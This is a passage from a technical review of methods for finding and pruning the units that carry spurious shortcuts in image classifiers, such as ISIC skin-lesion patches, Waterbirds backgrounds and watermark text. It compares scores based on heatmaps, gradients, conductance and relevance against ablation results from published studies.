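Retraining the head without removing any units raised worst-group accuracy to 71% but barely changed the average s-score, which fell from 0.40 to 0.39. A network can therefore do much better on its worst group while keeping units driven by patches, because a new head can give them less weight or offset them with other units. A learned mask that extracts a subnetwork, the approach of *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), had a much lower average s-score of 0.18, but its worst-group accuracy was only two points higher, at 73%.

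The high-scoring units therefore seem to be a minor cause of the shortcut in this classifier. Removing them while the original head still used them was the fairest test of their role, and it helped only a little. Most of the effect probably came from units below the cut-off, such as mixed units and edge detectors. Pruning may also have removed useful lesion evidence along with the patch signal, so that two larger effects partly cancelled out. Measuring the artifact effect before and after pruning would distinguish these explanations better than measuring accuracy does.

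The results of Ahsan and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the s-score study, fit the first explanation. Muting units of a sparse autoencoder helped far more on ISIC in their work than pruning native units did here. This evidence is only indirect because the networks and selection criteria differ.

Retraining the head does more than remove a shortcut, so its 71% accuracy is not a fair target for pruning. That is 14 points above the network's original accuracy on malignant lesions with no patch, and cancelling the effect of the patches could not have produced those 14 points. The 2023 study by Le and colleagues shows what else can change, and the table gives their ResNet-50's accuracy in each ISIC group.

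| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained head classifies more lesions as malignant in general, which raises accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on clean benign ones. It also still uses patches, since its accuracy is 18 points higher with a patch than without one for benign lesions, and 13 points higher for malignant lesions. This may be because the head learned to tell real patches from inserted ones. All the patched malignant images were edited, including the 60 in the validation set, from which the team drew the retraining images. Recognising the editing would help the head do very well on this test but would not help it in a clinic.

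Retraining also set 96% of the head's weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. The discarded ISIC units included patch-only detectors, but some mixed units kept large weights, so the new head still relied partly on units that a patch can redirect.

A component can depend on an artifact and have no detectable effect on the output. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) used chest X-rays to study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which tokens exchange information. Of the 144 heads in one network, one focused on the written annotations in the images. Its behaviour changed when the annotations were masked or painted out, confirming that it responded to them. Yet ablating that head did not significantly change classification (p = 0.34), nor did ablating all three heads identified as annotation readers (p = 0.53). These tests could have missed a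 small effect, and other heads may carry the same information. Either way, choosing units by heatmap score would have meant pruning heads whose removal does not measurably help.

### Why vision transformers have few high-scoring units

Le and colleagues also applied the s-score to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Its average score was 0.14 on Waterbirds and 0.23 on ISIC, where ResNet-18 averaged 0.40. They suggest that global attention explains the low averages, because every token can draw on the whole image from the first layer, which makes a unit less likely to depend on one region alone.

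The Waterbirds average of 0.14 is suspiciously low. Backgrounds fill most of the picture, so even random heatmaps should score well above that. Either nearly all the units have heatmaps that fall mostly on the bird, which would be odd in a network that still represents the background, or many of the heatmaps are empty and count as 0.

Grad-CAM can easily produce blank heatmaps in a transformer. In a standard ViT-B/16, only the class token feeds the classifier head, so the gradients for the final tile tokens are zero, and so is the weighted sum that forms the heatmap. Wall and colleagues found nearly blank maps in the last layer. They also counted well over 100 plausible ways to apply Grad-CAM to a single ViT-B/16, depending on the layer, the internal quantity and the gradients used. A low average score therefore means little unless the researcher specifies these choices.

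With a suitable layer, Grad-CAM can locate objects about as well in this transformer as in a convolutional network. Nishankar and colleagues computed the heatmap at the input to the last block, where the tile tokens still affect the output. On average, 56% of the heatmap fell inside the object's outline for ViT-B/16 and 58% for ResNet-50, compared with 18% for a random map. These heatmaps were for class scores, so heatmaps for single units may be worse.

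Integrated gradients, the method that Darbinyan and colleagues used on DINOv2, worked much less well on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 in the same benchmark. The pixel with the highest attribution fell inside the object's bounding box in 92% of images for ResNet-50 but only 64% for ViT-B/16, compared with 61% for a random pixel. Poor heatmaps could therefore have contributed to the failure on DINOv2.

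They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same heatmap method did much better on DINOv2 when it selected from an autoencoder's output instead of the native units. When Darbinyan and colleagues used it to choose 100 of the autoencoder's coordinates, worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 79.8% for 100 native units. The autoencoder may have made almost any selection easier, and testing 100 randomly chosen coordinates would show by how much. Still, DINOv2 most likely does mix birds and backgrounds within its units.

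The model and the heatmap method, Grad-CAM, remain equally plausible causes of the low scores for Le and colleagues' ViT-B/16. Counting the empty heatmaps and averaging the scores over the rest would do much to show which is responsible. If the Waterbirds average then rose towards the level expected by chance, the low scores would have come mainly from Grad-CAM.

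## Scoring units by their contribution to the classifier's output

Unlike masked attribution, output contribution estimates how much each unit adds to the classifier's output, which can be a class score or the gap between two scores. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit on a given image, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each unit.

### Gradient times activation

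Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the score gap $g$ would fall if unit $k$ output zero. Treat $g$ as a function of the unit's activation $a_k$ and hold the rest of the layer fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion around the current activation gives

$$g(0) \approx g(a_k) - a_k\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k} ,$$

so zeroing the unit costs the gap about $a_k\,\partial g/\partial a_k$, the activation times the gradient. A channel has one activation at each position $p$ of its map, and the estimate for the whole channel is the sum

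$$A_k(x) = \sum_p a_k(x,p)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k(x,p)} .$$

Molchanov and colleagues derived their 2016 pruning criterion this way, using the training loss in place of $g$. They ignored the remainder of the expansion, $\tfrac12 a_k^2$ times a second derivative, partly because it requires a lot of computation and partly because they expected it to be small in networks with ReLU units.

In such networks, the score gap is piecewise linear. The estimate is exact unless zeroing the unit switches a later unit on or off, or changes which position has the largest value in a max-pooling step. The error can then be large. For example, if a later unit computes $\max(0, a_k - 1)$ and $a_k$ is 1.1, the later unit outputs 0.1. Its gradient is 1, so the estimated drop in its output from zeroing $a_k$ is 1.1, eleven times the true drop of 0.1.

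### The penultimate layer

There is no such error under a linear head. The score gap is a weighted sum of the pooled activations $F_k$, so its gradient with respect to $F_k$ is the head weight $v_k = w_k^{\text{benign}} - w_k^{\text{malignant}}$ on every image. Gradient times activation is $v_k F_k$, which is exactly the term that pruning deletes. The average difference in $v_k F_k$ between patched and clean images equals the unit's causal use, which is the head weight times the paired activation contrast.

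A researcher without paired images can still multiply the head weight by the ordinary contrast, but any class confounding in the contrast remains in the product. The multiplication may make the confounding worse, because a unit that detects waterbirds well has a high ordinary contrast and probably also a large head weight.

### Earlier layers

In layers further from the head, the gradient replaces the fixed weight and varies from image to image, so a unit's contribution can change even if its activation does not. Suppose a unit outputs 2 with or without a patch, but the patch changes which later units are active and lowers the gradient from 0.5 to 0.2. The unit's contribution then falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Zeroing the unit would change the artifact effect by about 0.6, but its activation carries no information about the patch, so replacing it with its value on the clean image would change nothing.

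The two replacement values therefore need different estimates. The difference between the two images' products of gradient and activation approximates the result of zeroing a unit in both images. The change in activation multiplied by the gradient on the artifact image, $(a_k^{+} - a_k^{-})\,\partial g/\partial a_k$, approximates the result of inserting the clean value. The two estimates always agree only in the penultimate layer.

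The accuracy of a gradient-based score can also depend on whether it is computed before or after batch normalisation. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) multiplied each channel by a gate, a constant equal to 1, and used the gradient with respect to the gate, which is another way to compute gradient times activation. In the first convolution of each block of a ResNet-18, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.955 with the effect of removing channels when the gate came after batch normalisation, and 0.275 when it came before. This is probably because normalisation during training divides a channel by its own standard deviation, so shrinking the channel slightly beforehand changes nothing downstream. The gradient is then near zero, even though removing the channel altogether does matter.

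Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a block's output directly to what later blocks receive. Multiplying an early block's output by the final weights measures only its direct contribution and misses its effect through later blocks. *reward-lens* (2026) compares such direct contributions with the effects of intervening on 64 components of reward models, which are language models that score answers. For one model, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256. On one test pair, the largest direct contributions came from the last three layers, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, while the largest causal effect, 30.31, came from the first layer. The early components act mainly through the layers after them. A gradient through the whole network includes those indirect routes, at least to first order.

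### Conductance

Gradients describe only the effect of small changes around the current image, so they can miss redundant units. In the earlier example, where a later unit computes $\min(1, u+v)$ and both inputs are 1, the sum is 2, so both gradients are zero. Gradient times activation therefore scores both $u$ and $v$ as zero, just as ablating them one at a time does.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance to deal with saturation of this kind. It applies integrated gradients to hidden units, adding up the effect of every small change in the unit as the input moves from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

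$$\text{Cond}_k(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k(t)}\,\frac{d a_k(t)}{dt}\,dt .$$

In the example, let $u$ and $v$ rise together from 0 to 1. Each has a gradient of 1 until both reach 0.5, when their sum reaches the cap, and a gradient of 0 after that. Each unit therefore gets a conductance of 0.5, and together they account for the full output of 1. Neither value measures the causal effect of a single unit, since removing either one alone would leave the output at 1. Conductance divides a joint effect among the units that produce it, which helps to find redundant units but can mislead someone who plans to prune only one.

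The original formula also sums over all input pixels, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found it slow to compute. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule to show that the sum simplifies to the shorter formula above. In practice, the researcher takes perhaps ten steps from baseline to image, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, and adds the products.

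The conductances of a layer's units add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. This is useful for shortcuts because the baseline doesn't have to be black. If the baseline $x'$ is the clean image and $x$ is the same image with a patch, the conductances add up to the artifact effect for that pair.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an amount of "relevance" at one class output and passes it backwards. Each unit hands its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied, so each layer holds the same total. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used a version that counts only positive inputs. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, then

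$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^{+}}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^{+}}\,R_j ,$$

where $(\cdot)^{+}$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A channel's relevance is the sum over its positions.

Suppose three penultimate units add 3, 1 and −2 to a class score, for a total of 2. Only the positive contributions, which sum to 4, receive relevance. If the output starts with a relevance of 2, the first unit gets three quarters of it (1.5), the second gets one quarter (0.5) and the third gets none. Zeroing the first or second unit alone would lower the score by 3 or 1, while zeroing the third would raise it by 2. This version of relevance does not match ablation even with a linear head, and it cannot identify units that oppose a shortcut.

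Yeom and colleagues start every image with a relevance of 1 instead of the class score, so that confident predictions don't dominate the average. This suits compression but causes problems when comparing images. Suppose a lesion detector adds 2 to the benign score on both images of a pair, while a patch detector adds 0 on the clean image and 2 on the patched one. The lesion detector's share of relevance drops from 1 to 0.5, even though its contribution has not changed. Starting from the class score gives the correct differences here, 0 for the lesion detector and 2 for the patch detector.

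Relevance also depends on how the network is implemented, so units can receive different relevance in two networks with identical outputs. For this reason, Yeom and colleagues had to merge each batch normalisation layer of their ResNets into the preceding convolution before computing relevance.

### Contrasting artifact and clean images

Ranking units by their contributions on patched images may not identify the ones that carry the shortcut, because the largest contributions on a patched benign image may come from units that recognise the benign lesion. The table shows the contributions of four hypothetical penultimate units to the benign-minus-malignant gap on one pair of images.

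| Hypothetical unit | Clean image | Patched image | Contrasted contribution | Contribution from inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects benign lesions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Detects patches | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Responds to the lesion alone, but switches to the patch | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Responds to patches, favours malignant | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The lesion detector ranks first when units are scored on the patched image alone. Pruning it would reduce the gap on the clean image from 3.5 to 1.0 and leave the artifact effect at 0.8. When units are scored by contrasted contribution, which is the patched column minus the clean column, the patch detector ranks first and the lesion detector scores zero. The contrasted contributions sum to the artifact effect.

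If no clean copy exists, the researcher can keep the patched image and count only the positions inside a mask of the patch:

$$A_k^{M}(x) = \sum_p m(p)\,a_k(x,p)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k(x,p)} ,$$

where $m(p)$ is the mask at the resolution of the activation map. This also gives the lesion detector zero, provided its map is active only on the lesion. It overrates the mixed unit, however. The patch adds 1.2 through that unit but also suppresses its response to the lesion, which was worth 1.0, and the lost response lies outside the mask. Masked contributions in the table add up to 1.8, more than twice the true effect.

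The mixed unit is awkward to prune under any of these scores because removing it reduces the artifact effect by only 0.2 and takes away 1.0 of lesion evidence on the clean image. The clean column is worth keeping after the subtraction because it shows this loss before anyone prunes the unit.

Comparing a unit's contributions between unpaired images requires the same precautions as comparing its activations, such as using images from one class. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) also account for noise. They subtract a unit's mean contribution on reference images from its mean on target images and divide by the standard error of the difference, as in a t-test. A unit with a small but consistent difference can then outrank one with a large difference on only a few images, which may not be what the researcher wants.

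### Choosing the output, the sign and the baseline

Measuring a unit's contribution to only one class score can exaggerate its role. If a patch raises a unit's activation by 2, and the unit's weights are 1.5 for benign and 1.4 for malignant, the benign score rises by 3 and the malignant score by 2.8, so the gap between them changes by only 0.2. With more than two classes, there is no single gap to measure. Shrikumar and colleagues, working with ten digit classes, subtracted a unit's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

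The training loss, the usual choice in compression research, is less suitable. With two classes, the size of its gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability of the correct class. For a benign image with a gap of 6, this is about 0.0025, compared with 0.5 when the gap is zero. Scores based on the loss therefore give almost no weight to confident, correct predictions, and a shortcut makes the classifier most confident on the training images where patch and label agree. A patch also lowers the loss on benign images and raises it on malignant ones, so averaging over both can cancel its effect.

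Compression research also tends to discard the sign of a unit's contribution. Molchanov and colleagues took the absolute value on each image in 2016 because the average gradient of the loss tends to zero as training converges. The average gradient of a score gap does not tend to zero in this way, and absolute values can hide a shortcut. A unit that contributes −1 on the clean image and 1 on the patched one accounts for 2 of the artifact effect, but the difference between its absolute values is zero. Subtracting first, and taking absolute values only at the end if at all, avoids this error.

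Even the signed average can hide units that support the shortcut on some images and oppose it on others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features, reports that attributions for individual inputs had an advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, and that averaging removed this advantage.

The baseline used to compute a score should match the intended ablation. Dhawan (2026) showed this in *FlyHack*, using a model of the fruit fly's visual system trained to estimate motion. The model has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to ablate every one. Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its mean on other films and compared the measured effects with gradient-based scores. Their Spearman correlation was 0.126 when the scores were computed with a baseline of zero and 0.872 when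 the baseline was the mean.

The same change raised the AUROC for finding important connections only from 0.933 to 0.970. With a mismatched baseline, one may therefore still find many of the right components but rank them badly. These figures are for connections rather than channels, in a recurrent network that predicts motion, so they may not carry over to an image classifier. The principle should carry over, because it follows directly from the Taylor expansion.

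### Agreement with ablation in compression research

Most comparisons of contribution scores with ablation come from 2016–2019 research on shrinking networks or explaining their predictions. They are now mainly of historical interest, and they measure a unit's importance to the task rather than its contribution to an artifact's effect. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared several criteria with the absolute change in training loss after removing each channel. The table gives the Spearman correlations for rankings within layers.

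| Network and images | Gradient × activation | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Weight magnitude | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

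The second-order estimate comes from optimal brain damage, a 1990 pruning method that uses the curvature of the loss. Gradient times activation is best or tied for best in every row, but its lead over mean activation varies by layer. In VGG-16 on birds, it scored 0.95 in the first layer, compared with 0.65 for mean activation. Both scored 0.77 in the last convolutional layer, where researchers most often look for shortcut units.

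Raw scores from different layers were not comparable. When the team ranked all of VGG-16's channels together, the correlation was 0.14, and it rose to 0.73 only after they rescaled the scores within each layer. The 2016 criterion also did poorly on a newer network, ResNet-101. In the 2019 study by Molchanov and colleagues, its correlation was 0.287 across all layers and 0.586 within layers, compared with 0.965 and 0.870 for the version with gates after batch normalisation. These results are a reason not to apply the 2016 formula unchanged to ResNets, which much of the research on shortcuts uses.

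Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how well four filter scores correlate with the drop in the top class score when a single filter is ablated from an Inception network. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they ablated the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. The Pearson correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence (an average gradient that leaves out the activation) and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. This similarity makes the score well suited to pruning a single unit, but it biases the test when the plan is to prune many.

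Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units together in a digit classifier. They reset the 10% of units furthest from their values on a black image and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.7 for conductance with 100 steps and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the difference from the reference. DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation that also compares each unit with a reference, had an error of 145.7. The extra steps of conductance did not reduce the error here, although the researchers warn that saturation could make the plain gradient much worse elsewhere. Conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds, while each of the other two methods took about 15.

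Yeom and colleagues tested relevance by pruning the lowest-scoring filters and measuring accuracy. They pruned 55% of a ResNet-50's filters and retrained the network on a set of scene photographs. Accuracy was then 85.4% with relevance, 80.3% with gradient times activation and 80.2% with weight magnitude, compared with 88.3% for the unpruned network. With ten images per class and no retraining, the gaps were larger, and accuracy with relevance was up to 51.8 points higher than with gradient times activation on ResNet-50 and up to 61.8 points higher on ResNet-18.

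Shortcut removal depends on the top of the ranking being reliable, whereas compression depends on the bottom. A small experiment by the same team measured how stable the top is. They trained networks to separate two crescents of points and recalculated the scores with different sets of ten sample points per class. On average, 93% of the 250 highest-ranked units stayed the same under relevance, but only 51% under gradient times activation. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and a relevance score that drops negative contributions will consistently miss some units.

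### Recent evidence from language models

Research on language models has also compared gradients with activations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (November 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of units that work together. For each of a million prompts, they picked the five highest-scoring units in every layer, then grouped units that often appeared together. They repeated this with eight different scores.

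Their measure of success is coverage, the share of prompts that at least one group explains. A group explains a prompt if it passes three ablation tests within the same set of layers. Removing the group must substantially change the predicted next word, and so must removing nearly all the feed-forward units in those layers. Removing all of those units except the group and a few that are almost always important must roughly preserve the prediction.

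| Score used to pick units | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation magnitude | 2.72% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The activation-only scores did no better than groups with shuffled members. This is a strong baseline because the team shuffled units among successful groups found with gradient times activation, so it contains only units already selected using the gradient. The result therefore does not mean that activation is worse than choosing units at random.

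The gap between roughly 10% and 3% is good evidence that a strongly active unit may not matter to the output. This evidence applies only partly to shortcuts. Coverage depends on the grouping method and the test thresholds as well as on the score, and it measures how many prompts are explained rather than how well the score ranks units. The team also didn't test activation contrast. A unit that is very active on every prompt scores high on activation magnitude but would have a contrast of zero between two kinds of prompt.

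It may be impossible to evaluate a ranking of single units in a large language model. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), the median effect of ablating one unit was $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, below the smallest effect the method could measure reliably, $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$. The ranking from one half of the data did not predict the ranking from the other half. Image classifiers have far fewer units, but many channels in their earlier layers also have effects close to zero, so the same problem can arise.

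The 2026 study of SHAP found that agreement between several attribution methods did not track agreement with causal effects, though researchers sometimes find such agreement reassuring.

### Tests on image classifiers

More recent comparisons on vision models have given conflicting results for integrated gradients. *NeurFlow* (2025), which maps how groups of units in image classifiers influence one another, reports that integrated gradients ranked units better than relevance propagation and plain gradients, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, a related method. Shah and colleagues found that conductance and internal influence predicted the effects of ablation poorly.

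The difference may lie in what Shah and colleagues ablated. They removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in an ImageNet ResNet-50, over a thousand at once, and correlated the change in output with the sum of the filters' scores. Even when the scores were the measured effects of ablating each filter alone, the correlation was only 0.34. They also set the filters' weights to zero, and because batch normalisation follows, each filter's channel then has a constant output that may not be zero. A score built for a different baseline would do worse because of that mismatch, as Dhawan's did.

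The paper's own method, COAR, reached 0.65. For each image, it ablates many random sets of filters, records the output each time, and fits a linear regression that gives every filter one coefficient. The coefficient estimates how much a filter adds to the output when other filters are missing too, which is closer to the situation during pruning. COAR needs 100,000 runs of the ResNet-50 per image, over four times as many as ablating each filter separately.

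The team then used the coefficients to edit classifiers without retraining. On Waterbirds, they compared contributions between groups using 20 training images from each, then ablated 210 of a ResNet-50's filters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64% to 83% with no loss of average accuracy. On CelebA, ablating 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5 points. Ahsan and colleagues expected ablating a network's units to be catastrophic, but these results are evidence against that as a general rule.

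Part of the gain could still come from something other than reduced reliance on the shortcut. Shah and colleagues use the margin of the correct class as the output to explain, so filters that generally lower one class's score will appear harmful to a group from that class, whatever the background. Removing them could raise worst-group accuracy while the classifier still uses the background.

An experiment with paired images avoids this difficulty. The team trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs in which half of the airplanes carried a blue square. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They computed contributions on ten images with and without the square, then ablated the 25 filters, out of 2,306, that did the most harm with the square relative to without it. Accuracy with the square rose to 84%, and accuracy without it changed by no more than a point. The correlation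 between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so these filters caused most of the square's effect. COAR estimated the contributions from tens of thousands of ablations per image, and the experiment did not test whether gradient times activation would have found the same 25 filters from two passes.

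## Selecting units by both what they detect and how much they matter

A unit can respond to an artifact without affecting the output, and a unit that strongly affects the output may be detecting the lesion. Some researchers therefore prune a unit only if it passes two tests. In the label test, a person or a model describes what the unit detects, such as "text" or "band-aid". In the output test, the researcher measures how much the classifier depends on the unit.

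If both tests have fixed cut-offs, the same units pass in either order, so the order affects only the amount of work. The order changes the result when one test keeps a fixed number of units. Suppose a watermark detector ranks ninth in its contribution to a class. A researcher who keeps the top five units and then labels them will miss it, but would find it by labelling the whole layer first and then ranking the watermark detectors.

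Labeling units by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers who do it usually run the output test first. A model can label a whole layer cheaply, but its labels may be wrong. Wrong labels are one possible reason pruning about 850 "fishing" units from the satellite-image classifier changed nothing.

### Salient ImageNet

The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which gives about two million pairs of class and unit. To find the pairs worth labelling, Singla and Feizi scored unit $j$ for class $i$ by

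$$IV_{i,j} = w_{i,j}\,\overline{F_j}(i) ,$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the head weight and $\overline{F_j}(i)$ is the unit's mean activation on training images that the network assigns to the class. This is the unit's average contribution to the class score. They kept the top five units for each class. Their network was adversarially trained, meaning that it had learned to resist small pixel changes designed to mislead it, which tends to make units easier to interpret.

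Paid online workers then saw the five images that most activated each unit, with heatmaps and with versions altered to activate the unit more. Five workers judged whether the highlighted feature belonged to the object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. Of the 1,160 class-unit pairs in the first 232 classes, 160 were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious.

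Five images are a small sample, so the team showed workers 15 images, drawn from the 260 in the class that most activated the unit, and asked whether the heatmaps showed the same feature. A majority agreed for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the labels are less reliable for the units that someone might want to prune.

A unit is core or spurious only in relation to a particular class. Singla and colleagues found a unit, probably a mountain detector, that was spurious for marmots, skis and the Alpine ibex but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of a flower detector that is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. Pruning the mountain detector would remove good evidence for volcanoes. In the penultimate layer, a researcher could instead zero only its weight for the marmot class.

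### Objections to the ranking and the labels

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that the top five units for a class often duplicate one another. For the class "groom", four of the five responded to nearly the same images, yet the workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four labels were decided by 3–2 votes. Pruning by these labels would leave one of the four near-copies in place. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid split votes by requiring two labellers to agree.

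Duplicates also take up places in the top five. Ranking by mean contribution makes rare artifacts harder to find. For example, a bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images. If a unit adds 4 to the hummingbird score on those images and nothing on the others, its mean contribution is 0.6. A unit that adds 1 on every image ranks higher, although it adds less when a feeder is present. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious unit for hummingbirds, but Neuhaus and colleagues found that feeders influence the network used to build Salient ImageNet.

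Neuhaus and colleagues also question whether the spurious features matter to classifiers at all. Singla and Feizi had added noise to either the core or the spurious regions of images and measured how much accuracy four standard networks lost. On average, they found no significant difference between the two losses. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the spurious features are harmful. They call a feature harmful if it alone makes the classifier predict the class.

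There seems to be no published reply, but Singla and Feizi had already interpreted the result differently. If a classifier relied mainly on core features, noise in the core regions should lower accuracy much more than noise in the spurious regions. Similar losses therefore suggest that the networks do not distinguish much between core and spurious features. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for any of the core regions.

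This reply is reasonable, but noise may disrupt a classifier wherever it falls. Adding noise to random regions of the same size would help separate this general disruption from the effect of losing the feature. The noise test also measures whether a classifier needs a feature when the object is present, while Neuhaus and colleagues want to know whether the feature is enough to produce the class prediction without the object. A classifier could pass one test and fail the other. Neither test measures the effect of ablating the labelled units, and the noise test used different networks from the one that supplied the units.

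### Correcting one class score

Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of units instead of single units. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activation by its head weight and used principal component analysis to find the main ways these contributions vary across the class's training images. The class score is then a constant plus one term $\alpha_l(x)$ for each component $l$.

Their output test is stricter than requiring a high average contribution. For each component, they started from a grey image and changed its pixels to increase that component. They kept the ten components per class whose images gave the highest confidence in the class. Two people then checked whether each component showed something other than the class object, and agreed that 322 components in 233 classes were spurious. The first round of labelling took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet.

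To correct the classifier, the team subtracts the positive part of the spurious components from the score of class $k$:

$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\} .$$

Removing flags from the evidence for "flagpole" leaves the other class scores unchanged, so flags can still count as evidence for other classes.

The team tested this on 7,500 images that show a spurious feature without the class object, measuring how well the class score separated them from real images of the class. For their adversarially trained ResNet-50, the correction raised the mean AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. When they transferred the correction to a standard ResNet-50, the mean AUROC rose only from 0.851 to 0.860.

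The team had used the same components to help choose the test images, which could have inflated the gain, so they collected ten more images for each of three classes without using the network. The correction reduced false predictions of "flagpole" from seven to none, of "gondola" from eight to four, and of "hummingbird" from six to three. The sample is small, but it suggests that the choice of test images does not fully explain the gain.

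### MILAN: labels from a captioning model

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, label first and measure importance second. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most activate a unit, marks the regions where it is active, and generates a description of what the regions have in common. It picks the description $d$ that maximises

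$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d) ,$$

where $E$ is the set of marked images and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first term rewards descriptions that fit the images, and the second penalises generic ones that would fit almost any unit. The team trained the captioning model on human descriptions of about 20,000 units.

The shortcut was the correct class name, written in the corner of half of the training images from ten ImageNet classes. A ResNet-18 was trained on this dataset and tested on 1,000 images with a random class name, which was usually wrong. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

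The researchers examined 1,024 units, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ablated each of these 300 units alone and measured the drop in accuracy on ordinary validation images, then ablated the units cumulatively, starting with the least important.

| Units removed | How the team chose the number | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
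| None | – | 58.8% |
| 13 text units | Accuracy on the misleading images | 63.7% |
| 8 text units | Accuracy on validation images | 61.9% |
| Units of any kind, in the same order of importance | Accuracy on the misleading images | Under 59.8% |

The result for eight units is the fairer estimate, since a researcher could not normally tune the number of units on the final test images. Removing unimportant units regardless of their label helped much less (last row), so the label made a difference.

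Removing the least important text detectors first protects ordinary accuracy, because the network can most easily do without them. However, the order isn't based on how much of the text's effect each unit carries. It may even put the units that carry the most last, because about half of the validation images carry a correct class name, where reading the text helps. Suppose that removing one text detector would lower accuracy by two points on the validation images but raise it by six on the misleading ones, while removing another would change neither. The method would remove the second detector first.

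The procedure probably still worked because many validation images show both the right object and the right word. Removing a text detector then changes few predictions, even though the same detector can cause an error when the word is wrong. By this measure of importance, such a unit looks the same as one that does nothing.

Hernandez and colleagues added the text themselves, so they could have compared the same images with and without it and ranked the 300 units by their causal effect on the classifier's predictions. They could also have removed the text units in random order, since the published comparison tests whether selecting units by label helps, but not whether the order of removal does. Even the best result closed less than half of the gap between 58.8% and 69.9%.

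### Zeroing the watermark filters

Relevance propagation can combine the two tests in one number, the relevance a unit receives from inside the artifact. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) restricts the backward pass to one filter at a time to give each filter its own heatmap. The paper applies this method to a VGG-16 and an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle, and ranks the filters in one layer by their relevance within the watermark.

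They then looked at example images to find out what the top filters detected. The images that most activated these filters suggested white strokes, while the images on which the filters were most relevant to a prediction showed white strokes in written characters specifically. A unit's label can therefore depend on which of these two sets of images the labeller sees.

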